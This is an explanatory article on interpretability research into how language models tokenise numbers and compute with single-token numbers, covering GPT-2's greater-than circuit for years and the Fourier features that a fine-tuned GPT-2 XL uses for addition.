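# Single-token number ranges in interpretability research on language models

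## How language models split numbers into tokens, and why researchers choose numbers that stay whole

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Interpretability researchers try to work out which internal computations produce the prediction. Simple arithmetic is one of their standard test cases because every sum has one right answer and they can generate as many sums as they need.

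Three studies have shaped the usual account of how language models compute with numbers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced how a small model compares years within a century. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that models use wave-like patterns to add numbers up to 260. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the addition of numbers below 100 as movement along a helix. In all three studies, each number used in the calculation was a single token, or unit of text, and so was the answer. Ordinary numbers often take several tokens, and many models split even short ones. Whether the findings apply to other numbers and models therefore depends first on how the text is split into tokens.

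### Splitting text into tokens

A token is a unit of text that a language model reads or predicts in one step. The tokeniser, which developers fix before they train the model, splits text into tokens. Most tokenisers use some version of byte pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts from single characters, finds the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). The tokeniser then applies the same merges to new text in the same order.

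This procedure does not treat digits as parts of a place-value system. Numbers that people write frequently tend to stay whole, but their neighbours may be split. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3's vocabulary has a token for 710 but not for 711. Longer numbers are split just as irregularly. According to the blog post *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023), the GPT-2 tokeniser splits 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1.

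Later developers imposed rules on digits. The number 1000 is a convenient test, and *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (2024) gives its encoding in three models:

- GPT-2 has no cap on digits per token and encodes 1000 as one token.
- GPT-4 allows at most three digits per token, which yields 100 and 0.
- Llama, in the early versions of Meta's model family, gives every digit its own token: 1, 0, 0, 0.

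Tokens that hold several digits, such as 1000 or 578, are whole-number tokens, and single digits such as 5, 7 and 8 are digit tokens. Tokenisers that cap whole-number tokens at three digits usually split numbers from the left. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) shows that OpenAI's o200k_base splits 1234567890 into 123, 456, 789 and 0. Splitting from the left can leave tokens out of line with place value. For example, 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, so the token 208 stands for 2,080. If the number is written with commas, as 8,302,080, its digits split into 8, 302 and 080, which match the millions, thousands and units.

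Both kinds of rule are still in use. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists the Qwen models and early Llama among those with a separate token for each digit. It lists newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open models among those with a token for every number of one, two or three digits.

A number encoded as a single token gives the model no direct access to its digits. The model receives 578 as an arbitrary vocabulary entry and has to learn in training that it ends in 8 or comes after 577. The 2024 and 2025 studies both found structure that many sums share, so *Integer tokenization is insane* went too far in concluding from the hidden digits that GPT-2 has to memorise sums like 54 + 72 = 126 one by one. Still, the hidden digits make single-token arithmetic scientifically interesting as well as convenient to study.

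### What happens to a number inside the model

All the models in the three studies are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. One prompt from Zhou and colleagues is "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:", and the correct continuation is 108.

Each token enters the network as a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output:

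h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

In a toy model with two-entry vectors, the vector at the position of the token 15 might start as (2, 1). If attention adds (0, 3) and the MLP adds (−1, 1), the next layer receives (1, 5). Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, and GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 48 layers.

An attention head moves information between positions. The model predicts the answer at the last position of the prompt. The token there contains no information about 15 or 93, so heads have to bring it from earlier positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position and has no access to the others, so it can help turn 15 and 93 into 108 only after heads have moved information about both numbers to its position. GPT-2 small, the model that Hanna and colleagues studied, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

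After the final layer, the model multiplies the last vector by an output matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. If 108 has a logit of 14 and 107 has a logit of 12, the model gives 108 about 7.4 times the probability of 107, because e² ≈ 7.4.

The logit lens applies the same output matrix to an internal vector that the model would normally pass on to further layers. If the best-scoring number is 104 after layer 25 and 108 after layer 40, the layers in between have refined a rough estimate. Researchers also apply the lens to the output of one component. A component that raises the scores of 106, 108 and 110 and lowers those of 107 and 109 adds the information that the answer is even.

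The logit lens reads vectors without changing them, so researchers use other methods to test whether a vector affects the output. In activation patching, they store the vector at 15 while the model processes 15 + 93, then run the model on 20 + 93 and replace the vector at 20 with the stored one. If the logit of 108, the answer to 15 + 93, goes up, the stored vector carried information about the operand (the operation's input number) and the model used it. Kantamneni and Tegmark measure this rise, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts.

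Path patching replaces a value only along chosen routes through the model. In GPT-2 small, the MLP of layer 10 affects the logits both directly and through layer 11. Hanna and colleagues take a sentence about a war that began in 1732 and recompute this MLP's output as if the war had begun in 1701. They send the altered output straight to the logits, while layer 11 still receives the original. Any change in the predicted end year must then come from the direct route.

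A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal vectors. Given the vector for 108, for instance, a probe for the last digit (108 mod 10, the remainder after division by 10) should return 8. Guessing would succeed one time in ten, so Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect probe:

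κ = (accuracy − 1/10) / (1 − 1/10)

An accuracy of 55% gives κ = 0.5. A well-known weakness of probes is that they can pick up information that has no effect on what the model does. Hanna and colleagues cite this as their reason for preferring interventions.

### Where the unbroken run ends

A tokeniser's single-token range is the unbroken run of integers, starting at 0, that it encodes as one token each. Zhou and colleagues put the upper limit for GPT-2 XL at 520. Kantamneni and Tegmark give limits of 361 for GPT-J (when a space precedes the number), 557 for Pythia-6.9B and 999 for Llama 3.1 8B.

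GPT-2 XL encodes some numbers above 520 as single tokens, so Zhou and colleagues' description of 520 as the maximum number that a single token can represent needs rewording. Hanna and colleagues had to remove years such as 1700 from their data because GPT-2 encodes them as one token, and Fu and colleagues count 819 single-token numbers below 1000 for both GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL.

*Integer tokenization is insane* checks the tokeniser directly. It plots the first 10,000 integers and finds that every one "up until 521" has its own token, so the unbroken run ends at 520. After that, single-token numbers come in patches, which include all the years from 1930 to 2020. This fits the count of 819. The run from 0 to 520 supplies 521 numbers, which leaves 298 among the 479 integers from 521 to 999, so more than a third of the integers in that range have no token of their own.

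GPT-2's vocabulary has separate tokens for numbers with and without a leading space, and the two sets have different gaps. The limit of 520 holds only for numbers without the space. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *bpe blues +*, went through the numbers from 0 to 9999 with a leading space and found the first split at 362, which becomes " 3" and "62". Kantamneni and Tegmark report the same boundary for GPT-J. Only 45% of three-digit numbers with a leading space stay whole. In the sum 181 + 181 = 362, for example, the answer is one token without a leading space and two tokens with one.

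### Four conveniences of a single-token number

Kantamneni and Tegmark say they used only single-token numbers "for simplicity". This simplifies an experiment by giving it one position to intervene on, prompts of equal length, an answer the model completes in one pass, and one vector for each consecutive integer. An experiment can have some of these properties without the others.

When an operand such as 15 is a single token, it enters the model at one position, so a researcher can replace it by replacing one vector. Llama 3 splits 1223 into 122 and 3, and 4567 into 456 and 7. If a researcher replaces the early-layer vector for 456 with the one for 122, the model now has 122 followed by 7, which amounts to 1227, a number from neither prompt. Patching both positions avoids this problem. In later layers, attention may have gathered the whole number at its last token, but the researcher then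 has to find out where and when that happens before starting the experiment.

Patching copies a vector from a position in one prompt to the matching position in another, so researchers want prompts of equal length. If an operand takes more tokens in one prompt than in the other, every later position shifts. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) tabulates these differences in token count. In Gemma and Qwen, 9 takes one token, 10 takes two and 100 takes three. Mistral and Phi add a token for the leading space, so their counts are two, three and four. In Llama 3, all these numbers take one token, so replacing 9 with 100 doesn't shift the rest of the prompt.

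When a model gives each digit its own token, researchers can keep prompts aligned by fixing the number of digits, for example by using only operands from 100 to 999. This is not enough for GPT-2, which can split numbers of the same length differently. Nostalgebraist found four-digit numbers that take one, two and three tokens (4761 becomes " 4", "76" and "1"). Numbers with the same token count can also split in different places, as 2249 and 2250 do with two tokens each.

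A transformer computes one set of logits each time it runs through its layers. If the answer 108 is one token, the model does the entire calculation in a single pass, and one logit measures how strongly it favours the right answer. Longer answers take several passes. For 578 + 645 = 1223, a model whose tokens hold up to three digits first produces 122 and then, with 122 now part of its input, produces 3. It can leave the last digit to the second pass, whereas it would have to compute that digit in the first pass if the answer were a single token. If each digit is a separate token, there is another difficulty, because the model has to write the leading 1 before it has written the columns that produce the carry.

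Hanna and colleagues worded their prompt so that the answer is a single token, even though the full year takes two. The prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", already includes the century, so the model only has to supply the last two digits.

Fourier analysis splits a series of evenly spaced measurements into waves of different periods. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave of period 10 follows the last digit. If every integer from 0 to N − 1 has one token, researchers can stack the tokens' vectors in order and treat them as such a series. Zhou and colleagues do the same with the model's output, using the logits of consecutive numbers. Their waves have periods of 520/k for whole numbers k, so k = 260 gives period 2, k = 104 gives period 5 and k = 52 gives period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark stopped at 360 in GPT-J, one short of the limit, because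 360 has more divisors than 361.

Gaps in the single-token numbers quickly spoil a Fourier analysis. If 711 has no token and the rows close up, 712 moves into 711's row, and every number after it is in a row of the wrong parity until the next gap. A digit-token model has a different problem, because its vocabulary has only ten number vectors, 0 to 9, which cover a single cycle of a wave with period 10. Gaps matter less for probes, which are trained on each number as a separate example, so Fu and colleagues could use all 819 of GPT-2's single-token numbers.

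### Limits on operands and limits on answers

The single-token range of GPT-2 XL reaches 520, but Zhou and colleagues used operands only up to 260 so that the answers would also stay within the range. The largest possible sum, 260 + 260, is exactly 520. By the same reasoning, the ceiling on operands for the other models is half the largest number in their single-token range.

| Model | Single-token range | Largest operand if both may reach it | Largest operand in the study |
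|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (Zhou and colleagues) | 0–520 | 260 | 260 |
| GPT-J (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | 0–361 | 180 | 99 |
| Pythia-6.9B (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | 0–557 | 278 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | 0–999 | 499 | 99 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark justify capping operands at 99 by the need for single-token answers in all three models. But their largest possible sum is 198, and GPT-J would have allowed sums up to 361. The need for single-token answers explains why they capped the operands, but not why they chose 99. Their addition data contain no three-digit operands.

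Researchers can also keep answers within a limit without capping both operands at the same value. In one of their training experiments, Fu and colleagues include every pair of numbers whose sum is at most 999, which allows 900 + 50 but excludes 900 + 200. This gives 500,500 ordered pairs, compared with 250,000 if each operand had to be below 500.

The limit on answers restricts some operations more than others. In a subtraction with a non-negative result, the answer is never larger than the first operand, so limiting the operands is enough. In multiplication with answers up to 999, two equal operands can be no larger than 31, since 31 × 31 = 961 and 32 × 32 = 1024. The answers also limited which years could be used in the year task. GPT-2 could in principle continue "17" with "00", but ordinary text never contains that token sequence because 1700 is a single token. Hanna and colleagues therefore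 excluded such years, and they drew the last two digits of the start year from 02 to 98 so that every prompt had at least one valid and one invalid ending.

Tests on larger numbers can include multi-token answers without multi-token operands, or the reverse. In Llama 3, 999 + 1 has two single-token operands, but its answer is split into two tokens, 100 and 0. In 1000 − 1, the first operand takes two tokens and the answer takes one. To answer 999 + 1, a model could represent both operands exactly as the single-token studies describe and still need a different procedure to write out 1000.

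## 2023: how GPT-2 compares years within a century

The prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" stops halfway through a year. Any ending from 33 to 99 makes sense, because a war ends after it starts. GPT-2 small gives these endings most of its probability, although nobody trained it specifically to compare numbers. Hanna and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the network are responsible.

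GPT-2 splits each year in this study into two tokens. For example, 1732 becomes 17 and 32, and the operand is the second token, 32. The team left out years that GPT-2 keeps as single tokens, such as 1700 and those of the twentieth century. The model has to compare two tokens, the 32 in its input and the ending it is about to produce. The century is the same in both years and plays no part in the comparison.

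Every prompt follows the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX is the century and YY the two-digit start year. The noun is one of 120 for things that take time, such as dynasties, pilgrimages and marriages, and YY runs from 02 to 98. The study gives the range of centuries as 11 to 17, which allows at most 7 × 97 = 679 start years. But its 10,000 evaluation prompts draw on 768 valid years between 1000 and 1899, so the evaluation must have included more than the stated seven centuries.

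### Two scores for a comparison

Probability difference is the total probability of the endings after YY, minus the total probability of the endings up to and including YY:

probability difference = Σ p(y) over y > YY − Σ p(y) over y ≤ YY

Suppose a model given the start year 1732 assigns 88% of its probability to the endings 33 to 99, 7% to 00 to 32, and the remaining 5% to tokens that are not two-digit numbers. Its probability difference is 88 − 7 = 81%. A model that spread its probability evenly over 00 to 99 regardless of the start year would average about −2% across start years from 02 to 98.

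A model could also score 100% by always answering 99, without comparing anything. Hanna and colleagues therefore added cutoff sharpness, which looks only at the two years on either side of the start year:

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

If the model in the example assigns 7% probability to 33 and 1% to 31, its cutoff sharpness is the difference, 6 percentage points. The model that always answers 99 would score zero for nearly every start year.

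GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on probability difference and 6.0% on cutoff sharpness, and its most likely end year was valid every time. The probabilities jump just after the start year and drop 15 to 20 years later, probably because GPT-2 has learned from its training text how long wars and pilgrimages usually last. The output therefore depends on more than which year is later. For a war that began in 1732, 1799 is as valid as 1740, but GPT-2 gives it much less probability.

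### Following the start year through the network

In the altered prompts for path patching, every start year ends in 01, so 1732 becomes 1701. Almost every ending is later than 01, so a component that receives the 1701 version will raise the probability of endings such as 15, which are wrong for 1732. If patching a component lowers the probability difference, it matters to the task.

Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the direct path from each component to the logits, one component at a time, and found that MLPs 8 to 11 mattered most, along with head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9). Layer numbers start at 0, so MLP 11 is the last. MLPs don't have access to earlier positions in the prompt, so attention heads have to bring the 32 to them.

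They then looked for components that act through those four MLPs. MLPs 10 and 11 depend mostly on the MLPs before them. MLP 9 also depends on head 9.1, and MLP 8 depends on six heads in layers 5 to 8 (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11). All of these heads attend from the last position to the token 32. The logit lens shows that their output raises 32 above every other token in the vocabulary. Since a correct answer must be later than 32, the heads are only passing on the number, and the comparison happens after them.

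The MLPs compare the years in stages. The table shows which year endings each MLP raises, and how much performance drops when the altered input reaches the logits through that MLP, either directly or via later MLPs.

| Component | Endings it raises | Drop, direct route patched | Drop, routes through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | the start year itself | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | all later years | 28% | 32% |
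| MLP 10 | all later years | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | roughly the first 50 later years | not given | no later MLPs |

MLP 8 mostly affects the output through the other MLPs, while MLP 10 mostly affects it directly. MLP 11 seems to limit how long the event can last. The logit lens skips a normalisation step that GPT-2 applies before its output matrix, so the team repeated the neuron measurements with path patching. They found the same patterns, which differed only in size.

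An appendix traces the circuit back to the input. At the position of the 32, three heads in layer 0 and MLPs 0 to 3 build the vector that the later heads use. Including these early components lowers the circuit's score only slightly, from 72.7% to 71.5%.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit explains

The 72.7% comes from a test of the whole circuit. Hanna and colleagues sent the real prompt only along the circuit's connections and gave the 01 version to the rest of the model. The model kept about 89% of its original probability difference, and its cutoff became slightly sharper, at 8%. When they swapped the two inputs, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, far below the −2% of an even spread. Presumably the circuit still compared years but used 01 as the start year, so it raised the probability of early endings that were wrong for most prompts.

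Most of the behaviour, then, can run through these components, but later studies suggest that the circuit is neither the smallest nor the only one that works. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied three strict statistical tests to six published circuits. An ideal circuit should beat the full model as often as the full model beats it, leave no task information in the rest of the network, and contain no unnecessary connections. The greater-than circuit met none of these standards. Around half of its connections could be removed without making it a worse match for the full model. However, it matched the model better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so it is not an arbitrary selection.

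Shi and colleagues also ran a removal test similar to the one that produced −36.6%. Oddly, giving the altered input to the entire model did less damage than giving it to the circuit alone. They concluded that removal tests are not enough to judge a circuit, particularly when the replacement values come from an altered prompt. The same caution applies to the −36.6% result, which shows that the circuit strongly affects the output but not that the rest of the model can't do the task.

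*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports a different set of heads, found by automated search. With all the MLPs left in place, these heads scored 76.1%, compared with 76.8% for the heads found by hand. GPT-2 seems to have several partly overlapping ways of getting the start year to the MLPs.

The choice of 01 also affects the results. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier findings that the components a search recovers depend on how researchers alter the prompt. In the year task, head 7.10 attends only weakly to the start year when that year ends in 01. Swapping in the 01 prompt therefore changes how strongly the heads attend to the start year, as well as which year they pass on. Hanna and colleagues found that patching only the part of the heads that determines where they attend reduced performance by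 15%.

### Ten neurons that roughly compare, and none that does it alone

MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron computes one number from its input, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by that number. Its contribution to the logit of an ending y is therefore a product:

contribution = a(YY) × w(y)

The activation a depends on the start year, while the weights w are the same for every prompt. Changing the start year can therefore strengthen or weaken a neuron's fixed pattern of endings, but cannot shift the pattern to different endings. A comparison requires such a shift, because the boundary between wrong and right endings moves with the start year.

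Several neurons together can shift the boundary between unlikely and likely end years as the start year changes, even though each neuron's own pattern is fixed. In a simplified example with only the endings 32, 33 and 34, one imaginary neuron makes 32 less likely and is active for start years 32 and 33, while a second makes 33 less likely and is active only for start year 33. When the war starts in 1731, neither neuron is active and all three endings remain possible. When it starts in 1732, the first neuron rules out 32. When it starts in 1733, both are active and only 34 is left.

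The real neurons have broader and less regular effects. One of the ten most important raises the scores of late endings whatever the start year. Another lowers the scores of all endings when the start year falls in roughly the last ten years of the century, where few valid endings remain. Hanna and colleagues found that the combined contributions of the top ten formed a rough greater-than pattern, which was much clearer with the top 100 or 200. Giving most of the other neurons the 01 input had almost no effect.

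*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) again identifies MLP 10 and head 9.1 as important, and gives a simpler description of the MLP. Researchers train a transcoder to imitate an MLP's output with only a few of the transcoder's units, called features, active at once. Using all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", the analysis found features that respond to a range of start years and raise the logits of the endings that follow. A handful of these features recovered most of the model's performance, while doing the same with neurons would have taken many more. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance, possibly because it raises the logits of all endings about equally, and even the complete transcoder performed worse than the original model. Overlapping ranges of years are still the best short description of what MLP 10 responds to and promotes.

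### Years in order, with no proven role

Hanna and colleagues took the vectors that enter the MLPs on one prompt for each of the 97 start years and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Plotted on the top two directions, the vectors run clockwise in order of start year. The output of head 7.10, which belongs to the circuit, has the same layout, but the output of head 7.8, which is outside the circuit, does not. Much of the order is already present in the embeddings of the two-digit tokens, where 02 to 09 form a separate cluster.

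Two experiments failed to confirm that the MLPs compare years by reading positions along this curve. Removing the PCA directions hardly changed performance. The team also erased the start year from the heads' output using LEACE, a method that removes all the information about a property that a linear readout could extract. The probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%, so the ordered layout may play some part. But the model kept about four-fifths of its score without that layout, so it must have another source of information about the year, either in a form that linear methods miss or along a route that the experiment did not alter.

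In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) did find a causal role for ordered number representations, though in a different model and task. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reads each digit as a separate token, prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". Its number vectors also lie on a curve, but the comparison uses a single straight direction within that space. One attention head copies the first number's value along such a direction to the position of the second number. Neurons in the next MLP compare the two numbers within limited ranges, and neurons one layer later combine these results into an answer that holds over the whole range. This is similar to GPT-2, where attention heads also fetch the operand and MLP neurons each cover part of the range.

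The two studies also tested causation differently. Hanna and colleagues removed information and checked whether the model could still do the task, while Hindupur and colleagues replaced it and checked whether the answer changed. When Hindupur's group copied values from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, now treating the first number as the larger one. They say this shows that the direction is sufficient to change the answer, but that the model might be able to do the task without it. A removal test can miss a feature the model uses if another computation takes over. The ordered years in GPT-2 may well matter, and swapping one year's position on the curve for another's would be a fairer test than deleting the curve.

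### The same circuit on other prompts

If the circuit performs a general comparison, it should also work in sentences that aren't about how long something lasted. Hanna and colleagues tested this with a range of other prompts. When GPT-2 used the year circuit on a prompt, they measured how much of the model's performance remained if only that circuit received the real prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-2's endings | Performance kept by the year circuit |
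|---|---|---|
| An event "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | higher than YY (correct) | 98.8% |
| A price range from 17YY dollars to 17 | higher than YY (correct) | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | higher than YY (correct) | 67.8% |
| An event "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | higher than YY (wrong) | over 90% |
| An event "lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | higher than YY (wrong) | over 90% |
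| "17YY is smaller than 17" | always YY (wrong) | different components |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" | spread around YY | different components |

The price prompt shows that the circuit isn't tied to dates. For the rising list, GPT-2 used the whole year circuit plus MLP 7 and two more heads, and adding these three components raised the figure from 67.8% to 90.3%.

GPT-2 also used the same circuit on prompts where it led to wrong answers. When a prompt gave an end date and asked for the start date, or used years BC, the correct ending was lower than YY, but GPT-2 still made higher numbers more likely. For "17YY is smaller than 17", a higher number was correct and the circuit could have produced it, but GPT-2 used other components and repeated YY.

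GPT-2 also mostly continued short random sequences of four-digit numbers with a number higher than the last one. Lower endings did not become as likely as higher ones until the sequence had about 20 numbers. The year circuit produced this behavior too. The look of the prompt seems to trigger the circuit, and the meaning of words like "ended" and "BC" has little influence.

Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. With 97 start years and 100 possible endings, a table of 9,700 entries would cover the entire task. The MLPs may hold something like a compressed version of this table, and the experiments do not rule that out. The absence of a "less than" counterpart is evidence against a general grasp of order, but GPT-2 also succeeds with prices, so any such table is not specific to history.

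### Other models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, gave the year prompt to the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All but the smallest ended up with about the same score. The ability also appeared at a similar point in training, at roughly two billion tokens, just after the models had formed induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. In the year prompt, the current token is 17, which also appears earlier in 1732, so an induction head would attend to 32. This would explain how the heads find the operand so reliably.

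The Pythia result is good evidence that the behaviour is common and that similar attention heads support it. It is weaker evidence about how the Pythia models compare years, because Tigges and colleagues tracked only attention heads through training, and in GPT-2 the MLPs perform the comparison.

*What Survives Distillation?* (2026) reports that DistilGPT-2, a compressed GPT-2 with six layers instead of twelve, kept 87.7% of the greater-than performance despite having no layers 8 to 11. Of the six heads the study names as the original circuit, only two, in layers 0 and 1, have a counterpart in the smaller model. Those six do not match the seven heads in layers 5 to 9 that Hanna and colleagues describe, so the 87.7% figure is better evidence about the behaviour than about the circuit. Even so, a model can evidently do this task with half the layers.

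### What the fixed century leaves untested

Every prompt in the 2023 study supplies the first two digits of the end year, and they always match those of the start year. If the last token were 18 instead of 17, a war that began in 1732 could end in any year of the 1800s, so 05 would be as valid as 55. If the circuit still responded to the 32, it would raise the probability of only 33 and above and miss about a third of the valid endings, those up to 1832. To do better, the model would have to compare 17 with 18 first and let that result override the comparison of the last two digits. An induction head wouldn't find the 32 either, because the prompt contains no earlier 18.

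Hanna and colleagues also ran GPT-2 on prompts that stop before the century, so that the model had to choose it. Of the probability GPT-2 gave to the 100 most likely tokens, 94% went to valid continuations, meaning either a century no earlier than the start year's or a single token for a complete later year. GPT-2 can evidently handle centuries to some extent, but they tested only its behaviour here, so the year circuit may or may not be involved.

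Single-token years raise another problem because their last two digits have no position of their own. In 1932, for example, no head can attend to the 32 separately. The model would have to extract it from the vector for the whole year, or compare whole years directly. Researchers can easily use such years by accident. Shi and colleagues illustrate the task with a war that lasted "from the year 1973", which is the kind of year the original study excluded.

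The 2023 study also did not test numbers of different lengths. For example, a reign that began in the year 87 could end in 112, even though the last two digits of 112 are less than 87. GPT-2 has a single token for each of these numbers, so token count is not the obstacle. The study mapped the circuit's effect only on two-digit endings, so it is unknown whether the same MLPs also raise the probability of 112 after 87.

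Later work has done little to fill these gaps, largely because it reuses the original format. The benchmark prompts in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) run "from the year 1363 to 13", with 1363 changed to 1301 in the altered version. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses only years in the 1700s. *Certified Circuits* (2026) crosses a century boundary with a war that began in 1799 and ended in either 1800 or 1840, but it counts only 1800 as correct. Both years are later than 1799, so the prompt tests whether the model favors the next year, which a greater-than circuit would not explain.

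Even the Qwen experiments did not test close pairs such as 42 and 47 or 99 and 100, which one would expect to be harder. Hindupur and colleagues used numbers of equal length with different first digits, at least 10 apart in the two-digit case, so the first digit was always enough to tell which was larger. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) describes probes that estimate the size of two numbers written in different notations. Comparisons based on those estimates become unreliable when the numbers differ by less than a factor of two. GPT-2's cutoff between 31 and 33 is far finer, but GPT-2 only had to compare two-digit tokens in the same format and within one century.

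## 2024: Fourier features in sums of numbers up to 260

The sum 15 + 93 has only one answer, whereas a war that began in 1732 could have ended in many different years. To answer correctly, a model has to find the right part of the number line and then choose 108 over 107 and 109. Zhou and colleagues found that a version of GPT-2 XL trained on sums does this with Fourier features, which are waves of different lengths. Long waves raise the logits of all numbers near 108, and short waves raise the logits of numbers with the same parity or last digit as 108.

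The team started with the released GPT-2 XL, already pretrained on general text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on addition alone. Each example asks for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 260, using one of five templates such as "What is the sum of 15 and 93?" or "Put together 15 and 93." The team used 80% of the examples for training, 10% for validation and 10% for a final test. After 50 passes through the training data, the model got 99.74% of the 3,420 test sums right, missing nine.

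Ignoring order, there are 34,191 pairs of numbers from 0 to 260, and the dataset has 34,240 examples. Each pair therefore appears about once, and most test sums were not in the training set, though they were close to sums that were. For example, if 15 + 93 was in the test set, 15 + 92 and 16 + 93 were probably in the training set.

### From an estimate to an exact answer

Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer to see when the answer appears. Between layers 20 and 30, the highest-scoring number is usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct sum, and later layers correct the error. They read this as a sign that the model calculates the sum, arguing that certain layers would produce a memorised answer directly, as in earlier research where a single MLP turned the name of a country into its capital. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a model could also spread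 a lookup over many layers.

Individual components produce two kinds of output pattern. For 15 + 93, most MLPs raise the logits of numbers close to 108, which Zhou and colleagues call approximation. Other components raise the logits of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by some small number, however far they are from 108. They call this classification. For example, the MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of even numbers, and the attention output in layer 40 raises the logits of numbers that match 108 modulo 5 and modulo 10.

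### Logits as a sum of waves

Because every number from 0 to 520 has its own logit, the discrete Fourier transform can describe these patterns more exactly, as a sum of waves. For N values x(0), x(1), …, x(N − 1), it computes two sums for each whole number k:

A(k) = Σ x(n) cos(2πkn/N)

B(k) = Σ x(n) sin(2πkn/N)

Wave k has a period of N/k. Its strength is √(A² + B²), and the relative values of A and B determine where its peaks fall.

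Suppose a model had only four numbers, 0 to 3, with logits 3, 1, 3 and 1. For period 2 (k = 2), the cosine alternates between 1 and −1, so A = 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 4 and B = 0. For period 4 (k = 1), both sums are 0. The logits are therefore a constant plus one wave of period 2 that peaks at even numbers. With logits 1, 3, 1 and 3, A would be −4, and the wave would be just as strong but peak at odd numbers.

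There are 521 numbers from 0 to 520, so N = 521. Since 521 is prime, none of the periods 521/k is exactly 2, 5 or 10. Zhou and colleagues used periods of 520/k, which include all three. With these periods, every wave has the same height at 0 as at 520, so the two answers are indistinguishable from the waves alone. This hardly matters, because only 0 + 0 and 260 + 260 produce them.

The team averaged the strengths over all test sums for the last 15 layers. Both the MLP and attention outputs have Fourier spikes, or unusually high strengths, at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Long waves are strong in the MLP outputs but much weaker in the attention outputs.

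The spike at period 2.5 follows from the decimal system. Any pattern that repeats every ten numbers is a constant plus waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, which are 10 divided by each whole number from 1 to 5. A component that favours the right last digit will therefore usually produce several of these spikes. For the same reason, the spikes alone are not enough to tell whether the model computes the last digit as a whole or combines parity with the remainder after division by 5.

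### How five waves pick out 108

In the final logits for 15 + 93, the five strongest waves are enough to identify 108. The table shows how in a simplified example, where waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 104 and 520 all have height 1 and peak at 108. In the real model, the waves differ in height and the long ones do not peak exactly at the answer.

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 104 | Period 520 | Sum |
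|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 107 or 109 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 106 or 110 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 103 or 113 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 98 or 118 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.8 |

The three short waves clearly separate 108 from its nearest neighbours but give 98, 108 and 118 the same score. Only the long waves give 108 a higher score than the other two, and the margin is small. The longest wave also helps separate 108 from 208, which scores 3.97 out of 4 on the first four waves but gains less than 0.4 from the period-520 wave. With waves like these, a small disturbance is more likely to turn 108 into 98 or 118 than into 107.

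Long waves cannot replace short ones because their peaks are too flat to distinguish neighboring numbers. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 is less than 0.01% lower at 109. Zhou and colleagues add that such a wave is hard to position, because the model would have to choose correctly among 520 places for the peak, compared with two for a wave of period 2.

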